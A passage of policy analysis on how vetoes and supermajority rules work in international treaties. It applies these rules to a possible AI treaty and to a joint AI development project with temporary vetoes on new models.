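Vetoes have delayed real negotiations, though governments have sometimes found ways past them. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline on access to medicines because one member prevented consensus. In the late 1980s, European governments stalled over catalytic converters for small cars until they changed from unanimity to majority voting. But they also agreed limits on pollution from power stations under unanimity. Britain was the main objector, and it gave way after the other governments isolated it by compensating its allies. A veto holder that expects to stand alone may decide that using its veto would do it more harm than good.

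### Ways to weaken a veto

Some treaties already let a supermajority overrule a few objectors. The International Whaling Commission can change its main rules with three quarters of the votes. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer requires its parties to seek consensus on amendments, but lets three quarters of those voting decide as a last resort. The test-ban treaty would allow an inspection if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved, so a suspected state couldn't block one by itself.

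A supermajority works less well for bringing a treaty into force, because a state that stays out isn't bound by it. If the test ban had needed only three quarters of its 44 named states, the 35 ratifications would have been enough to bring it into force. But it still would not have bound the nine holdouts, seven of which have nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty could instead require ratification by the few pivotal states and by a supermajority of the others. Suppose 44 states each have a 95% chance of ratifying, and two of them are pivotal. The treaty has a 10% chance of taking effect if all 44 must ratify, and about a 90% chance if it needs the two pivotal states and three quarters of the other 42. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, but no treaty rule could remove them.

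Weighted voting can give a single member an unstated veto. A member can block a decision alone if the other members together have too few votes to reach the required majority. Some decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 17%, can block them. In a joint AI project with a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes would have the same power.

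A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028, but if they fail, states will remain free to build the weapons, so a state that opposes binding rules has no reason to hurry. A treaty could put pressure on such states by imposing an interim ban if talks failed by a certain date. But they would foresee this and could refuse to agree to the deadline.

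A temporary veto is a more promising compromise for a joint project. For example, any one of five members could block a new model for a year, after which the other four could override the veto. If no votes changed, the final result would be the same as if the project had required only four approvals from the start, but the objector would have had a year to show the others its evidence. However, a year is a long time in AI development, and a member could use the delay to help its own companies catch up. The project could discourage this by requiring the objector to name the danger it suspects and a test that would settle whether the danger is real.

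An overruled member will probably accept defeat if it thinks the others have approved something merely wasteful, but it may also leave the project or try to sabotage it if it thinks the decision could lead to its own destruction. States that want to overrule a nuclear power on such a question need to consider what that power could do after losing the vote.
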